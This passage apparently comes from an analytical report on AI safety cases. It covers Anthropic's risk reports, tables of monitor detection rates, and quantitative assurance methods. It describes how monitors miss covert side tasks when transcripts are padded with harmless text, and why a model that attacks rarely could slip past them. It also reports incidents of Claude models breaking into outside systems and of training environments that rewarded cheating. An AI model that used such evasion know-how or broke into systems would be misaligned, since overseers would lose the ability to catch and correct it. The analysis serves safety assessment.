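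One assumption behind those tests had already failed again. In February Anthropic had written that its training didn't directly encourage models' reasoning to look a particular way. In April it disclosed that a technical error had given the software that scores training runs access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error had also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference it made.

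### Detection rates in the Mythos Preview report

Anthropic reported far more numbers for its monitors than for its interpretability work. The main monitor is another Claude model that reads transcripts of Mythos Preview's actions.

| Test of the monitor | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Side tasks in SHADE-Arena, with written reasoning | 97% |
| Successful side tasks in a private test based on Linux | 93% |
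| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| The same cases after a long stretch of harmless text | 63% |
| The same cases with long harmless stretches before and after | 32% |
| Best attack strategy a METR tester found | about 0% |

At 97%, the monitor would cut the number of undetected acts by a factor of 33, and at 32% by a factor of only 1.5. Anthropic considers the 32% case less realistic because in practice the monitor runs many times during a long transcript. The last row is a coverage gap that Anthropic knows about.

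Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview doesn't know the monitor's weaknesses and is bad at guessing them. It therefore expects the company traffic that the monitor doesn't cover to lower the detection rate by a fixed amount, and doesn't expect the model to seek out those gaps. If this is right, the average detection rate is a reasonable guide, but it would be close to useless if the model could learn where the gaps are. Anthropic admits that the protection depends significantly on secrecy, and it withheld details of the worst gaps from the public report to keep them out of future training data.

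Anthropic also argued that a model which attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. It assumed that a model has *n* good opportunities to attack and independently takes each with probability *p*. When *n* is large, the chance of exactly one attack peaks at about 37%, when *p* is 1/*n*, which leaves about a 63% chance of either no attack or at least two.

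This doesn't quite establish the claim, because more than half of that 63% is the chance of no attack. Among models that do attack at this rate, about 58% attack exactly once and 42% attack again. Doubling the rate raises the share that attack again to 69%, and cutting the rate to a tenth lowers it to 5%. So the argument works for a model that attacks fairly often but not for one that attacks very rarely. Anthropic has separate evidence that Mythos Preview is poor at choosing a low rate of action and sticking to it, and the argument depends on that evidence more than the calculation suggests.

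### August 2026 and later

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

The report is structured as a calculation. Anthropic defines the total expected harm from misalignment and splits it by whether the harm follows one of eight listed pathways and whether someone deliberately engineered the misalignment. It then divides the main part into harm from misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The expected harm from each is the product of three terms, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would lead to, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. But Anthropic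 rates these terms in words such as "high", "somewhat low" and "very low".

The structure is still useful, because a critic can attack one term without disputing the rest. It also shows how much depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Many of the other claims treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that none occurred, which is reasonable only if the models couldn't have hidden it. None of the eight main claims is specifically about interpretability, so interpretability evidence can enter the argument only as support for one of those claims.

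One of Anthropic's arguments about safeguards is a chain of four steps, each of which it considers likely given the ones before. It expects that a model trying to cause reversible harm would try several times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors operate, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the harm. The probability that all four hold is 41% if "likely" means 80%, and 81% if it means 95%.

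Events outside the company also affected the assessment. Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment was unlikely to emerge unless someone deliberately trained a model for it, but it became less confident of this after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic has since found gaps that nobody had listed. The same commentary notes that the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. Anthropic later assessed incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, and described searching about 141,000 transcripts and finding three cases. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not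 know about this incident when it published its February report on that model, and neither did METR when it reviewed the report.

These were failures of ordinary software and searches, which engineers understand much better than they understand a model's internals. An assessor estimating the coverage of an interpretability check should probably leave at least as much room for such gaps.

Other developers' safety cases contain no overall number to compare with Anthropic's ratings. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case kept their likelihood ratios private, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal.

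### A safety case with numbers

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence in a frontier AI safety case. They used the Assurance 2.0 method to assess an inability argument, which claims that a model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyber misuse.

Barrett and colleagues needed a probability for each claim at the bottom of the argument, and got these from a Delphi panel, where experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the others' estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. Language models played all the experts. This makes the exercise easy to repeat and leaves a full record of the reasons. It may also remove much of the benefit of a panel, since similar models are likely to share blind spots and can agree without adding independent evidence.

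The panel's confidence in three claims was 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives a confidence of 22% in the top claim. Adding up the doubts gives 52% + 19% + 44%, or 115%, which leaves a confidence of 0%. Both results are too low to justify releasing a model.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these two formulas for general use. If the three claims dealt with separate, equally large groups of concerns, the average would be 62%. If they were independent answers to the same concerns, the product of doubts would give 96%. The same three judgements can therefore support anything from 0% to 96%.

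The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. Because the confidences are multiplied, certainty about the 81% claim would raise the total only from 22% to 27%, while certainty about the 48% claim would raise it to 45%. To reach 95%, all three claims would need about 98% confidence each. Barrett and colleagues similarly thought that producing numbers could improve the safety case, though they found it hard to produce ones they could trust.

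### Whether to quantify at all

The most common objection to numbers is that they suggest false precision. A reader who sees "22%" may not ask whether the formula could equally have given zero. The standard warning comes from Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The 2.4% doubt that remains after a clean scan is also less exact than it looks, because it depends on a guessed coverage figure.

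Verbal estimates of probability can mislead just as badly as numbers. President Kennedy's advisers took encouragement from the "fair chance" of success given to the Bay of Pigs invasion, but the officer responsible for the phrase later explained that it had meant odds of about three to one against. A board of directors could misread "likely, though not certain" in the same way, and any disagreement about its meaning would stay hidden because everyone would accept the wording.

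Another objection to combining evidence numerically is the effort it takes. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* estimated 14 to 26 hours for a large argument. That would be a lot for an engineer who has to repeat the work after every change, but very little compared with the effort that goes into a frontier AI assessment. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot report on Opus 4 as a six-month project that required information from hundreds of people. The arithmetic would have added a few days at most. Finding and defending the inputs takes the most effort, and much of that work is needed for a verbal assessment anyway.

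Practitioners in established industries mostly avoid the calculations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* draws on interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. They relied mainly on review by colleagues, looking for specific reasons why an argument might be wrong, and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and were cautious about quantitative ones for reasons including the extra work, poor guidance, subjective inputs and doubt about whether the results could be trusted. The interviews are evidence of what people find usable, but they don't show that these practitioners' judgements are more accurate, because nobody interviewed could compare the two approaches against later accidents.

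Sensitivity analysis lets an assessor use numbers without trusting the final figure, by varying each uncertain input and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose the developer in the running example would release the model if doubt after a clean interpretability check were 3% or less. With a prior of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the check needs a coverage of at least 46%. Reviewers who put coverage anywhere between 50% and 80% can then agree on the release without settling on a figure. If the limit were 2%, the required coverage would be about 68%, and the decision would depend on which reviewer's estimate was used. With a prior of 10%, even the 3% limit would require coverage above 80%, which might lead the reviewers to examine the prior instead.

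A verbal assessment can't easily show how sensitive its conclusion is to the evidence, because nobody can work out how far "moderate" would have to fall before "very low" became "low". METR in effect asked for a sensitivity analysis when it asked Anthropic to identify its critical evidence, and Anthropic's numerical tripwires partly provide one.

Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover decisions made throughout development, so neither numbers nor better wording would satisfy them. Anthropic's later reports partly do this. For Mythos Preview, staff examined the training environments for incentives to cheat or seek power, monitored training as it happened, and tested the monitor on examples of cheating, of which it caught about 90%. Anthropic called the resulting protection "moderately strong" but acknowledged that the process had let some faulty environments through. An interpretability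 check on the finished model could then start from a lower prior probability of a problem, which might reduce the final doubt more than any realistic improvement in the check.
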